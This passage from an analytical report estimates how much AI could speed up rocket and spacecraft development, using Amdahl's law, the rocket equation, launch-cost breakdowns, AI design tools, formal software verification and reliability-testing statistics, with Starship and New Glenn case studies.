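Speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is the speedup factor for that share. The formula comes from computing, where it is known as Amdahl's law and gives the maximum speedup a program can get from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of AI agents.

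| Share of time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 84% | 4.1 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of design and paperwork followed by four years of building and waiting. If AI did the design and paperwork instantly, the project would still take four years, so it would go only 2.5 times as fast. If AI did that work ten times as fast as people, the project would take 4.6 years, so unlimited speed would save only another seven months. For the Florida review, p, the share of the time that AI could shorten, is at most 84%, and the 97 days of comment periods would remain however fast the AI was.

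With several groups, the forecaster divides each group's time by its own speedup and adds up the results. Take another ten-year project with these illustrative figures:

| Group | Years now | Speedup | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 4 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Skilled manual work | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Capital and construction time | 2.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Permissions | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

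The share of time taken up by permissions grows from 15% to 43%. Halving the time they take would now save nine months, while making the AI infinitely fast would save one month. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of AI research, where tasks that only people can do eventually determine the pace of progress if their share shrinks too slowly.

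### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that steps follow one another and that the list of steps stays the same. A capable planner can change both.

Overlapping steps can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic. SpaceX built a launch mount at the Florida pad under an environmental assessment that NASA had finished in 2019, years before the FAA completed its own review, so that part of the construction added nothing to the wait. But if design and licensing each take two years and run side by side, instant design saves no time, even if the formula shows a saving.

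Replacing a slow step can matter more than speeding up the fast ones. In the first ten-year example, the speedup was limited to 2.5 times because four years of slow work remained. If the planner finds a substitute for that work that takes one year, the limit rises to ten times. In NASA's cost study of orbital solar power, for example, using electric thrusters removes the need for 12 tanker flights per cargo ship. Amodei expects other limits to hold AI back at first, and then expects AI to get around them in more and more ways, except for physical laws.

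AI can also do more work in the same time instead of finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this with Gustafson's law, another rule from computing. A company might develop ten upper stages at once and build the best three. Each would take as long as before, but the company would be more likely to get at least one that works. A forecaster can reasonably start with a calculation for a fixed plan, but should then ask whether anyone could move or replace the slowest remaining step, or try several versions of it at once.

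### What the rocket equation requires

Rearranging Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the mass a rocket needs at launch for each tonne that reaches orbit:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

With the delta-v of 9.4 km/s and exhaust speed of 3.5 km/s used earlier, the mass ratio is 14.7, so only 6.8% of a single-stage rocket's launch mass reaches orbit, including the tanks and engines. If they weigh 5% of the launch mass, the payload is 1.8%. If they weigh 7%, the rocket can't reach orbit even without a payload. Burning hydrogen raises the exhaust speed to about 4.4 km/s and lowers the ratio to 8.5, close to the figure in the forum calculation *Rocket Equation*.

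Dropping a stage on the way up helps because the rocket no longer has to accelerate empty tanks. If two stages each supply 4.7 km/s, each has a mass ratio of 3.8, so 26% of the mass remains after each burn. If the stage's hardware takes 8%, the other 18% is what the stage carries. Two such stages deliver 18% of 18%, or about 3.3% of the launch mass, whereas a single stage with 8% hardware could not reach orbit.

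Pettit's *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* states that a rocket bound for orbit is 85–90% propellant and less than 2% payload. Starship, for example, carries 100 tonnes of cargo and roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant. Reusable stages deliver less payload than expendable ones because they also carry landing propellant and heat shields.

AI engineers could make the hardware lighter, but the gain is limited. Halving its mass in the two-stage example raises the payload from 3.3% to 4.9%. AI engineers can't raise exhaust speed much, because the energy in chemical propellants limits it.

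### How far launch costs could fall

Each kilogram carried from the ground to an orbit 600 km up gains 34 megajoules, 28.6 from its speed and 5.4 from its height. Starship burns about 11 kg of methane for each kilogram of cargo, which releases about 550 megajoules. Only about 6% of that energy ends up in the cargo.

Each kilogram of cargo also needs about 39 kg of liquid oxygen. At 16 cents per kilogram for methane and 10 cents for oxygen, the propellant costs $5.70 per kilogram of cargo. The higher price of delivered gas raises the total to nearly $10. Musk's 2019 figure of $900,000 per flight works out to $9 per kilogram. Physics determines how much propellant a given rocket needs but not the propellant's price, so cheaper energy could lower these figures.

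Falcon 9's list price is $3,200 per kilogram for a full load, hundreds of times as much. The investor newsletter longyield estimates in *SpaceX files for the largest IPO* that an additional flight costs SpaceX under $28 million, including about $250,000 to refurbish the booster. The table combines these figures with a rough estimate of $300,000 for propellant.

| Part of Falcon 9's list price | Millions of dollars | Share |
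|---|---|---|
| Propellant | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Refurbishing the booster | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Other costs of the flight, including a new upper stage | 27 | 37% |
| Left for fixed costs, development and profit | 46 | 62% |
| Total | 74 | |

An older estimate, from *How much does it cost to launch a reused Falcon 9*, is that an additional flight costs roughly $15 million. At that cost, about 80% of today's list price goes to fixed costs, development and profit, and AI may reduce the first two without reducing the profit.

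Raw materials make up little of the remaining cost. An empty Falcon 9 upper stage weighs about 4 tonnes, so even at $50 per kilogram its metal would cost only $200,000. Most of the $27 million must pay for people, factories and equipment. Raw materials would also be a small part of Starship's cost without full reuse, which Farrar thinks could be as much as $1,000 per kilogram.

Dinkin's *How low can launch costs go* quotes Musk's 2019 claim that Starship would be at least ten times cheaper per kilogram than Falcon 9. Based on Falcon 9's old list price, that means about $270 per kilogram, which is still around 30 times the cost of propellant. Fuel makes up roughly a fifth of airlines' costs. If launch companies reached the same ratio, launch would cost $30 to $50 per kilogram, which is a more realistic lower limit for rockets than the cost of propellant alone.

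### Waiting for Mars

Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so the planets return to the same relative position about every 26 months (1 / (1/365 − 1/687) = 779 days). JPL's *Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows* explains that the route needing the least propellant is a Hohmann transfer, which is half an ellipse that touches both orbits. Astronomy (2018) gives the travel time as seven to nine months.

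More propellant allows a faster trip. The table uses speeds from the forum discussion *Martian Launch Windows* (2005) and an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s.

| Trip to Mars | Speed gain from low orbit | Propellant per tonne of ship and cargo |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3.8 km/s | 1.8 tonnes |
| 6 months | 4.35 km/s | 2.2 tonnes |
| 130 days | 5.77 km/s | 3.8 tonnes |

Halving the travel time therefore takes about twice the propellant, not counting any needed to slow down at Mars. A faster trip doesn't remove the wait between departures. A ship can leave outside the best launch dates, but it then needs much more propellant or a longer trip. A programme that keeps to the best dates gets only four or five rounds of trial and correction per decade. With cheap ships, it could learn more from each round by sending many different landers.

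*Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* reports that radio signals take up to 22 minutes to reach a crew at Mars, and that the Sun can disrupt them for days or even months. An AI on Earth that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would experience the longest round trip, 44 minutes, as a three-day wait. AI running on Mars would avoid most of that delay, but someone would have to deliver the chips and a power supply first. The Moon is much easier, with trips of a few days and a signal delay of 1.3 seconds each way.

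### Reaching space without rockets

Everything launched from Earth needs the 34 megajoules to reach orbit, but the rocket equation applies only to vehicles that carry their own propellant. An electromagnetic track could supply some of the speed from the ground, and a launch loop would do so with a moving cable held about 80 km up. A space elevator would let vehicles climb a cable that is anchored near the equator and reaches beyond geostationary orbit.

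If a launch track supplied 1 km/s of the 9.4 km/s needed to reach orbit, a single-stage rocket with 5% of its launch mass in hardware could more than double its payload, from 1.8% of launch mass to 4.1%. But these systems need enormous structures, and the space elevator also needs a cable stronger than anything manufacturers can now make in bulk. The limits are mostly capital and construction time, and robots could change what is affordable. SpaceX intends to build an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon, which has no air and an escape velocity of 2.4 km/s, compared with Earth's 11.2 km/s.

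### Labour costs or slow steps?

One side of the dispute over AI's effect holds that nearly all cost is ultimately labour. Forethought puts labour at very roughly half the cost of producing machines and factories. The other half pays for parts, materials and equipment, which also took labour to produce. If labour is half the cost at every stage of production, its combined share is 75% over two stages and 94% over four. The rest includes payments for land, scarce minerals and the use of investors' money.

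The other side holds that a few slow steps determine the overall pace. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these steps weak links. One failed seal, for example, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger although nearly everything else worked. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti's model predicts output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that becomes detectable perhaps after 2100.

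Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks. The model's fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year in 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people would remain necessary even with unlimited computing power only if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any cost. It's hard to name such a task in building rockets, though many rocket-building tasks would be expensive to automate.

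The need for permissions supports the slow-step view more strongly. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen considers legal and institutional constraints more binding than Amodei does. Amodei himself says that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked.

The labour argument looks stronger for launch cost, and the partial-speedup formula can be used to estimate the effect if p is the share of cost instead of time. Suppose robots make labour 100 times cheaper and a launch now costs $1,000 per kilogram. If labour is half the cost and nothing else changes, the cost falls to about $500 per kilogram. If robots also make the parts and the factories, so that 95% of the cost counts as labour, it falls to about $60. It won't fall much further, because robots have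 other uses and their owners will charge for them.

The argument that slow steps set the pace looks stronger for predicting dates, at least in the first years. Cheap labour would let a company build more pads and ships at the same time, but the first flight from a new site would still have to wait for its permit, and a ship that missed its launch window to Mars would usually wait about two years for the next one.

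## Estimating how much AI speeds up hardware design

To apply the partial-speedup formula to a new engine or spacecraft, a forecaster needs to know how much faster AI does the design work and what share of the programme that work takes up. Companies and agencies publish many figures for the speedup but hardly any for design's share of the programme.

### How the tools work

Topology optimization works out where a part needs material. An engineer specifies the space the part may fill, the points where it attaches and the loads it has to carry. The software divides the space into thousands of small cells and chooses a density ρ between 0 and 1 for each. In the standard version it solves:

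minimise fᵀu, subject to K(ρ)u = f and Σ ρᵢvᵢ ≤ V

Here f is the list of loads, u the resulting displacements, K the stiffness of the whole part, vᵢ the volume of cell i, and V the material allowed. A low value of fᵀu means the part bends little. The software usually makes a cell's stiffness proportional to ρ³, so a half-dense cell uses half the material but has only an eighth of the stiffness. That pushes the solution towards cells that are either solid or empty.

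Engineers have traditionally used design software to refine a shape they had already chosen. In generative design, they enter only the goals and constraints, and the software proposes the shapes, as create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength* explains.

A computational engineering model is a program that encodes the physics and design rules for a whole class of machines. For a rocket engine, the user enters the propellant, thrust and chamber pressure, and the program works out the complete geometry, including the cooling channels. When the user changes an input, the program produces a new design within minutes or hours. Engineers take longer to write the rules and check them against tests.

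Detailed simulations of airflow or stress can take hours per design. Engineers can instead train a neural network on past simulations to predict the result from the shape in a fraction of a second. If training requires 1,000 full simulations, this saves no simulation time when engineers compare 1,000 designs, but it saves 99% when they compare 100,000. The predictions become unreliable for shapes unlike the training examples, so engineers still run the full simulation on the finalists.

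Language-model agents operate engineering software much as a person would. They write an input file, run the simulation, read the results and revise the design.

### LEAP 71's engines

Noyron, a computational engineering model from the Dubai company LEAP 71, is one of the best-documented cases. TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* describes the first hot fire (a test that burns propellant on a stand) of a Noyron engine, in England on 14 June 2024. The 3D-printed copper engine produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to hold up about 500 kg. According to the University of Sheffield, a partner in the project, the engine went from final specification to manufacturing in less than two weeks, and from print to hot fire in less than two more. Two weeks before manufacturing, LEAP 71 switched the propellants from alcohol and nitrous oxide to kerosene and liquid oxygen,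 and Noyron generated a new design to match.

The university's engineers gave LEAP 71 practical feedback while the company was writing Noyron, and the university credits their guidance for the engine working first time, although it also describes the design as autonomous, "without human intervention". People also did nearly everything after the design. A firm in Munich printed the engine and Sheffield machined it. On the day of the test, engineers started at about 9:30 am. They cleaned cutting fluid and metal chips out of the engine, whose cooling channels were as narrow as 0.8 mm, then fitted sensors, connected the plumbing, and fired the engine just before 6 pm. It burned once for 3.5 seconds and once for 12, and a later inspection found no damage. Airborne Engineering, which operates the test site, confirms the longer burn in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024).

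The team also found an error in Noyron's predictions. When they first blew nitrogen through the engine, the flow was 0.583 kg per second, 13% below the planned 0.67. A second test reached 0.654. The engineers suspected that the channels were rougher than expected and that the first test had cleared out some debris. LEAP 71 said it would change the channel geometry in future engines.

Two larger methane-burning engines, each with 20 kN of thrust, went from specification to first firing in under three weeks, according to company figures in TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines*. One had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle and ran steadily at more than 93% combustion efficiency. The other was an aerospike, whose exhaust flows along a central spike instead of inside a bell, and it fired only once because of startup problems.

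These are impressive results for three weeks' work, but neither engine is close to one that a launch company would fly. The best engines reach a combustion efficiency of around 99%. An exhaust speed 5% lower would cut the payload of the two-stage rocket in the earlier example by almost a fifth. Their thrust is also less than 1% of a Raptor's.

### NASA's evolved structures

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses commercial generative-design software to make metal brackets, mounts and similar parts, which he calls evolved structures. Engineers enter the requirements, the software evolves a shape, and automated machines make the part directly from the computer model. McClelland (2022) reports that this cuts development time and cost more than tenfold and more than triples structural performance, a combination of mass, stiffness and strength. Dezeen's *NASA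 uses AI to design hardware that is "three times better in performance"* reports a weight saving of two-thirds. The threefold improvement and the weight saving may be the same gain, since a part that is equally stiff at a third of the mass has three times the stiffness per kilogram.

McClelland told a NASA podcast that people complete one iteration every week or two, while the software completes about one a minute. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so the software iterates at least 2,400 times as fast, but development as a whole gets only about ten times faster. The partial-speedup formula gives that result if iteration used to take 90% of development time and the rest of the work takes as long as before. People still do some of that remaining work. NASA says a computer-aided design specialist starts each part from the mission's requirements.

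Later NASA slides give one to two days from requirements to a part ready for fabrication, and state that tests have demonstrated the process. McClelland is more cautious in *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, written for Goddard's engineers, saying that one day is possible for simple parts with known requirements and an experienced user. According to Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts*, balloon observatories, space weather monitors and space telescopes already use parts designed this way. But structural parts like these are only some of the work of designing a spacecraft. If they take up 5% of it, designing them ten times as fast saves 4.5% of the total.

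Lower mass also matters less as launch gets cheaper. McClelland cites a cost of $1.7 million per kilogram for the James Webb Space Telescope, which explains NASA's interest in light parts. But at Falcon 9's full-load price, taking two kilograms off a bracket saves only $6,400 in launch costs, so for a cheap satellite, designing the part faster could easily be worth more than making it lighter.

### Language models and model rockets

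*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) tested language models on two tasks based on student rocket competitions. The models picked a commercial motor from a list and set the rocket's dimensions, materials, fins and parachutes. A simulator flew each design, and a formula scored it. The score depended mainly on how close the rocket came to an altitude of 3,048 metres in the first task and to a distant landing point in the second. The table gives the best scores out of 100.

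| Designer | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose language model | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| One person with years of competition experience | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Small language model trained on the task | 80.0 | 95.6 |

In the altitude task, the best general-purpose models started at about 64 points and the human expert at 44, but the expert overtook them within five attempts. When Simonds gave two of the models 30 attempts, one levelled off slightly below the expert's best score and the other almost nine points below it. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so these plateaus are weak evidence about what AI can do now.

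The small model learned by reinforcement learning. It generated batches of designs, and training made it more likely to produce designs like the high-scoring ones. It needed about 3,000 simulated flights to beat the expert, who had only ten. Nobody could afford to build 3,000 rockets for this, so the method works only where a simulator is accurate enough to replace most flights.

Nobody built any of these rockets. In the best simulated landing, the trained model's design came down within 12 metres of its target, but the model was given the wind conditions in advance. If a rocket spends five minutes under its parachutes, a wind half a metre per second stronger than forecast moves the landing point by 150 metres.

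### Flight software

The evidence that AI can speed up checking is much stronger for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. It used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

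Anthropic's work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team started from existing tests that feed unusual data into a library to see whether it crashes. For each test, the team restated the expected result as a mathematical property, Claude wrote a proof, and a proof checker verified it. The proofs guarantee that 239 test programs will finish normally, with no crash or memory error, for any input under 64 MB.

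The proofs don't cover everything the libraries do, and Claude failed to prove some of its targets. The proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V chip running Linux. A flight computer often runs several tasks at once and has to meet deadlines, and radiation may cause errors in its memory.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another treated the figures as newton-seconds. Proving that neither program would crash would not have revealed the mistake. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what the software should do and modelling its surroundings. They work for a firm that sells verification, but the orbiter supports their point,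 because a proof could have caught the mistake only if someone had included the units in the specification.

### Why published speedups run high

LEAP 71 says it fired an engine about every four weeks for 18 months, or about 20 firings in total. Detailed public accounts cover only a few of them. If half the designs had failed, each working engine would have taken two designs. A tenfold speedup per design would then be a fivefold speedup per working engine, compared with engineers whose designs all worked. Conventional designs also fail, so a fair comparison needs both failure rates.

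The comparison with human designers is also usually a guess. LEAP 71's chief executive, Josefine Lissner, contrasts her company's two weeks with the "many months, or even years" of traditional engineering, but the company doesn't cite a conventional team designing the same engine. The two weeks also exclude the time spent writing Noyron. NASA's figures come from the engineer who developed the process, though NASA has no product to sell. A better trial would give the same specification to a team using the software and a conventional team, then count the hours each took to produce a part that passed the same tests. SpaceX and the other large launch companies would have the most useful data, but they seem to have published nothing comparable.

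A printed engine must also pass qualification tests before it can fly. Aspire Space (2026) announced in March that a 200 kN Noyron aerospike, meant for the upper stage of its planned reusable rocket, had been "successfully manufactured". 3D ADEPT Media (2026) reports that the print took 289 hours, or 12 days. The engine still had to go through acceptance checks, installation on a test stand and a hot-fire campaign planned for later in the year, and the results would shape the final version. According to DEVELOP3D, LEAP 71 expected this engine and a 2,000 kN one to be ready for takeoff four years after it announced them. Three weeks of design would be about 1.4% of that schedule.

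### From design time to programme time

At the 2024 test, people told TCT Magazine's reporter about engines that took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a test stand. Even if design took up the full two months, designing ten times as fast would only cut the total, with an 18-month wait, from 20 months to 18.2.

Larger programmes rarely publish how much of their time goes to design, but NASA's phases for Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, allow a rough estimate. Concept work and preliminary design ran from June 2015 to August 2019, final design and fabrication until March 2022, and assembly and testing until the launch in October 2024. The work before assembly took 6.7 of the 9.3 years, but it also included building parts, reviews and waiting for decisions. If design took half of that time, it took 36% of the whole programme.

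For engines the share is probably lower, because engineers build and fire so much hardware. Blue Origin began work on the BE-4 in 2011, first fired it in October 2017 and first flew it in January 2024, so about half the programme came after the first firing, though some of that time went to redesign. The Exploration Company (2026), a European firm, began its Huracán methane engine programme in 2022 and reached tests of the complete engine in early 2026, with 26 firings in seven weeks.

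The table applies a tenfold design speedup to all three programmes, with design at 25% or 40% of the original time.

| Programme | Actual years | Years if design was 25% | Years if design was 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huracán, start to tests of the complete engine | about 4 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| BE-4, start to first flight | about 12.5 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Europa Clipper, start to launch | 9.3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

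A tenfold speedup in design therefore makes the programme only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Instant design would make it 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, so it hardly matters whether a vendor's claimed tenfold speedup is really fivefold or a hundredfold. The forecast depends much more on the share of programme time spent on design.

The calculation could still underestimate AI, because it assumes that engineers build and test as many versions as before. If a programme goes through n rounds, and each takes d weeks of design, b of building and t of testing, its length is:

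T = n · (d + b + t)

Suppose a programme has ten rounds, each with 8 weeks of design, 6 of building and 4 of testing, for a total of 180 weeks. Designing ten times as fast cuts the total to 108 weeks. Halving the number of rounds instead cuts it to 90, and doing both cuts it to 54. AI could reduce the number of rounds by predicting test results more accurately.

Lissner says that Noyron's kerosene engines now work first time, but that its methane engines do not yet. A forecast that design tools alone will make programmes several times faster requires evidence that the tools reduce the number of rounds of testing, not just the design time.

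## Estimating how much hardware testing holds development back

The number of test rounds a programme needs depends on what its engineers want to learn. They may be looking for failures nobody predicted, checking a simulation against real temperatures and loads, or testing a finished design repeatedly to find out how often it works. Better simulations can replace many of the tests that check them, but they can't reveal a failure whose cause they omit, and they only partly replace the repeated trials that demonstrate reliability.

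Starship's Flight 12, in May 2026, had an unpredicted failure that firing the booster alone on the ground could not have revealed. As the two stages separated, the upper stage's engine startup left the booster's turn about 90 degrees off, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026).

Engineers usually work up to a flight in steps:

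1. They test valves, pumps and heat-shield tiles separately.
2. They fire a complete engine on a stand.
3. They fill a stage's tanks with very cold liquid and check that they hold pressure.
4. They fire the stage's engines while clamps hold it down, which is called a static fire.
5. They fly the rocket.

Each step generally costs more than the one before but adds conditions that the earlier steps lack. For example, a heating chamber can expose a tile to re-entry temperatures, but it can't also subject the tile to the shaking of launch and the flexing of the tank behind it on the same day.

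### How many trials show that a rocket is reliable

If a rocket works with probability R, the chance that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, engineers need enough successes that a less reliable rocket would have had at most a 1 − C chance of producing them. Without any failures, that takes:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing that a rocket is 99% reliable with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 with one failure. The table compares how long these trials would take at Starship's most recent flight interval, 46 days, and at Falcon 9's 2025 launch rate.

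| Reliability, with 95% confidence | Trials without a failure | One flight every 46 days | 165 flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 3.7 years | 2 months |
| 99% | 299 | 38 years | 1.8 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 377 years | 18 years |

Engines need far fewer flights than this because each Starship carries 39 of them. Eight flights provide more than 299 engine trials if the engines fail independently, but only eight trials of a return from orbit.

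Engine reliability and mission reliability also differ. If each engine is 99% reliable, all 39 of Starship's engines would work on only 68% of flights. If each stage can lose one engine and still finish its job, enough engines would work on 96% of flights. On both Flight 12 and Flight 14, Starship lost one engine on each stage during the climb and still reached space as planned.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials:

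n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) − w · n₀

Here n₀ is the number of failure-free trials of an older version or in a simulator, and w, between 0 and 1, is how much each one counts. If engineers have 400 such trials and count each as half a real one, they need only 99 real trials. But w is a judgement, and if the earlier trials turn out to be irrelevant, 99 successes show a reliability of only 97%.

### Reliability growth

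The formula assumes that the design stays the same, but engineers change a rocket after nearly every failure. Reliability growth models allow for this. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed in the 1960s that cumulative failures often follow a power law:

N(n) = λ · n^β

N is the expected number of failures in the first n trials, λ sets the starting level, and β is below 1 if the fixes work. The chance of failure on the next trial is about λβn^(β − 1).

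Suppose a rocket fails on five of its first ten flights. If β is 0.5, its failure rate after those ten flights is 25%, and it reaches 1% after about 6,250 flights. If β is 0.3, it reaches 1% after about 480. Learning more from each failure can therefore save thousands of flights, although ten flights are far too few to tell which β applies.

Starship's record shows how hard β is to measure. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) lists investigations after the first four flights, Flights 7 to 9 and Flight 12. That is four of the first six flights and four of the next six, so a growth model fitted to these counts would show no improvement. But Flight 12 achieved far more than Flight 1. SpaceX introduced new versions of the rocket on Flights 7 and 12, which brought new faults, and it kept setting harder goals. A forecaster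 who fits a growth curve should restart it at each major redesign.

### Starship's flights in 2026

| Interval | Days | What seems to have set it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 11 (13 October 2025) to Flight 12 (22 May) | 221 | New version, new pad, a booster lost on the ground |
| Flight 12 to Flight 13 (24 July) | 63 | Engine changes and an investigation |
| Flight 13 to Flight 14 (28 September) | 66 | Final preparation and a licence for orbital flight |
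| Flight 14 to Flight 15 (13 November) | 46 | Preparing and test-firing both stages |
| Flight 15 to Flight 16 (16 December at the earliest) | 33 | Preparing and test-firing both stages |

Flight 12 was the first flight of Starship's third version and the first from a new pad. Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises "epic" Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports two weather delays and one caused by a pad system, all short compared with the seven months since Flight 11. The upper stage survived re-entry with little heat damage, but several booster engines failed to restart and the booster hit the sea short of its target.

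The FAA then grounded Starship. According to Xinhua's *SpaceX targets Thursday for new Starship flight test* (2026), the investigation ended on 13 July, 52 days after the flight. It identified two probable causes, heat affecting propulsion parts and wrong settings in the engine alarms, and SpaceX listed four corrective actions. SpaceX launched again 11 days after the investigation ended, 63 days after the previous flight. Without the investigation, the rocket could probably have flown only slightly earlier, because SpaceX had test-fired the next booster only a few days before it ended, as Dinner (2026) reports in *SpaceX ignites all 33 powerful engines on Starship booster*.

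Flight 13 was a full-length success, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Nails Test Objectives For Starship-Super Heavy Flight 13* (2026). The upper stage for Flight 14 had passed a 60-second static fire by 21 August (24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Starship clears 60-second static fire ahead of its next flight test*), and Flight 14 launched 38 days later. SpaceX needed an FAA licence for this first orbital attempt, and it's unclear whether the licence or the remaining preparation took longer. After engines failed on the way up, SpaceX cut the flight from a planned ten hours to about three, as Boyle reports.

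SpaceX test-fired the Flight 15 booster on 25 October and the upper stage two days later (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX ignites giant Super Heavy booster engines ahead of daring Starship launch*; Wall, 2026, *SpaceX fires up Starship upper stage ahead of landmark Flight 15*). The rocket launched 17 days after the second firing. The tower caught the upper stage on 14 November after 22.5 hours in flight, but SpaceX had already diverted the booster into the Gulf of Mexico. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* mentions a low-fuel alarm, while *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* gives a guidance issue as the cause. Both could be true if poor guidance made the booster burn too much propellant.

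Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*, reports that Flight 16 could come 33 days after Flight 15, which would beat the shortest interval so far, 37 days in 2024. SpaceX is therefore close to the monthly target that its president, Gwynne Shotwell, named in June. These flights still use mostly new vehicles, so the shorter intervals show faster production and preparation rather than faster reuse.

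### When a ground test destroys the rocket

A failed ground test can delay development longer than a failed flight, even though ground tests are meant to make failures less expensive. In June 2025 a pressurised nitrogen tank burst inside a Starship upper stage before a static fire, wrecking the vehicle and badly damaging the test stand. Starship flew again 69 days later. In November 2025 the first booster of Starship's third version ruptured during a pressure test, and its replacement flew six months later on Flight 12.

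Blue Origin lost much more time. On 28 May 2026 its New Glenn rocket exploded during an engine test on the launch pad. Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026) notes that this was the company's only operational pad. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026) reports that crews cleared the wreckage in nine days. Blue Origin also redesigned its pad preparations to use a crane instead of rebuilding the destroyed machine that carried rockets out and raised them.

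Blue Origin announced on 5 August that New Glenn's explosion on the launch pad had begun at an oxygen valve on one BE-4 engine (Phelan, *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad*, 2026). It expected modified valves by the end of that month. In late October it still aimed to fly in November (SatNews, *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight*, 2026). A week later, the target was January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026).

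New Glenn will therefore be out of service for at least seven months. Finding the fault and making new valves should have taken about three months, and Washenko (2026), in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*, attributes the latest delay to slow repairs. Even if an AI had found the faulty valve on the first day, the next flight might not have been any sooner. A second pad would have helped more. SpaceX lost its upper stage at a separate test site, so its launch pad survived.

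### Engines that spent years on the test stand

In the F-1 engine, which powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, pressure waves in the combustion chamber sometimes grew until they destroyed the engine. Nobody could solve this by calculation, so from late 1962 engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to start the waves deliberately, then changed the injector until the waves died out within about a tenth of a second. This took roughly 2,000 full-scale tests over four years, or about ten a week, whereas the same number at one test every 46 days would have taken about 250 years.

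All 65 F-1 engines that flew worked. Alone, 65 successes show only that reliability was at least 95.5%, with 95% confidence. NASA had good reason to believe the true figure was higher, because it also had the ground tests.

Engineers also fired the Space Shuttle's main engine more than 700 times between 1975 and the first flight in 1981. These tests totaled about 110,000 seconds, equal to the engine time of about 70 Shuttle flights. Several engines caught fire or exploded on the stand. In 405 uses over 135 missions, only one engine shut down early in flight, because of faulty sensors.

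Engineers could not test the Shuttle's heat shield the same way, because no ground facility can reproduce a whole re-entry. On the 113th mission, in 2003, *Columbia* broke up because foam had struck its wing during launch and damaged the shield. The experience of more than a hundred earlier flights did not prevent the accident, even though NASA had seen foam strikes on many of them.

### Would AI need fewer flights?

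People who expect AI to shorten testing argue that engineers use only a fraction of the data from each flight. AI could compare every sensor reading with a simulation, correct the simulation, and choose the next test to settle the biggest remaining uncertainty. It could also run more tests at once. SpaceX already does some of this. Flight 13 tested several ways of attaching heat-shield tiles and carried tiles that measured the loads on them. On Flight 15, three of the satellites Starship released had cameras to inspect its heat shield, according to Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026).

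Sceptics reply that some physical effects appear only when hardware is used. Tiles crack, seals age and small gaps widen over repeated flights, and a simulation that leaves out one of these effects will be wrong however fast it runs. The loss of *Columbia* supports both sides. NASA had failed to properly model the kind of damage that destroyed the shuttle, but its data contained warning signs that a more careful analyst might have acted on.

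A simple model shows how much depends on this dispute. Suppose engineers want a heat shield that lasts 20 flights. They build a ship, fly it until the shield wears out, redesign the shield and start again. The total time is:

T = r · (b + k · τ)

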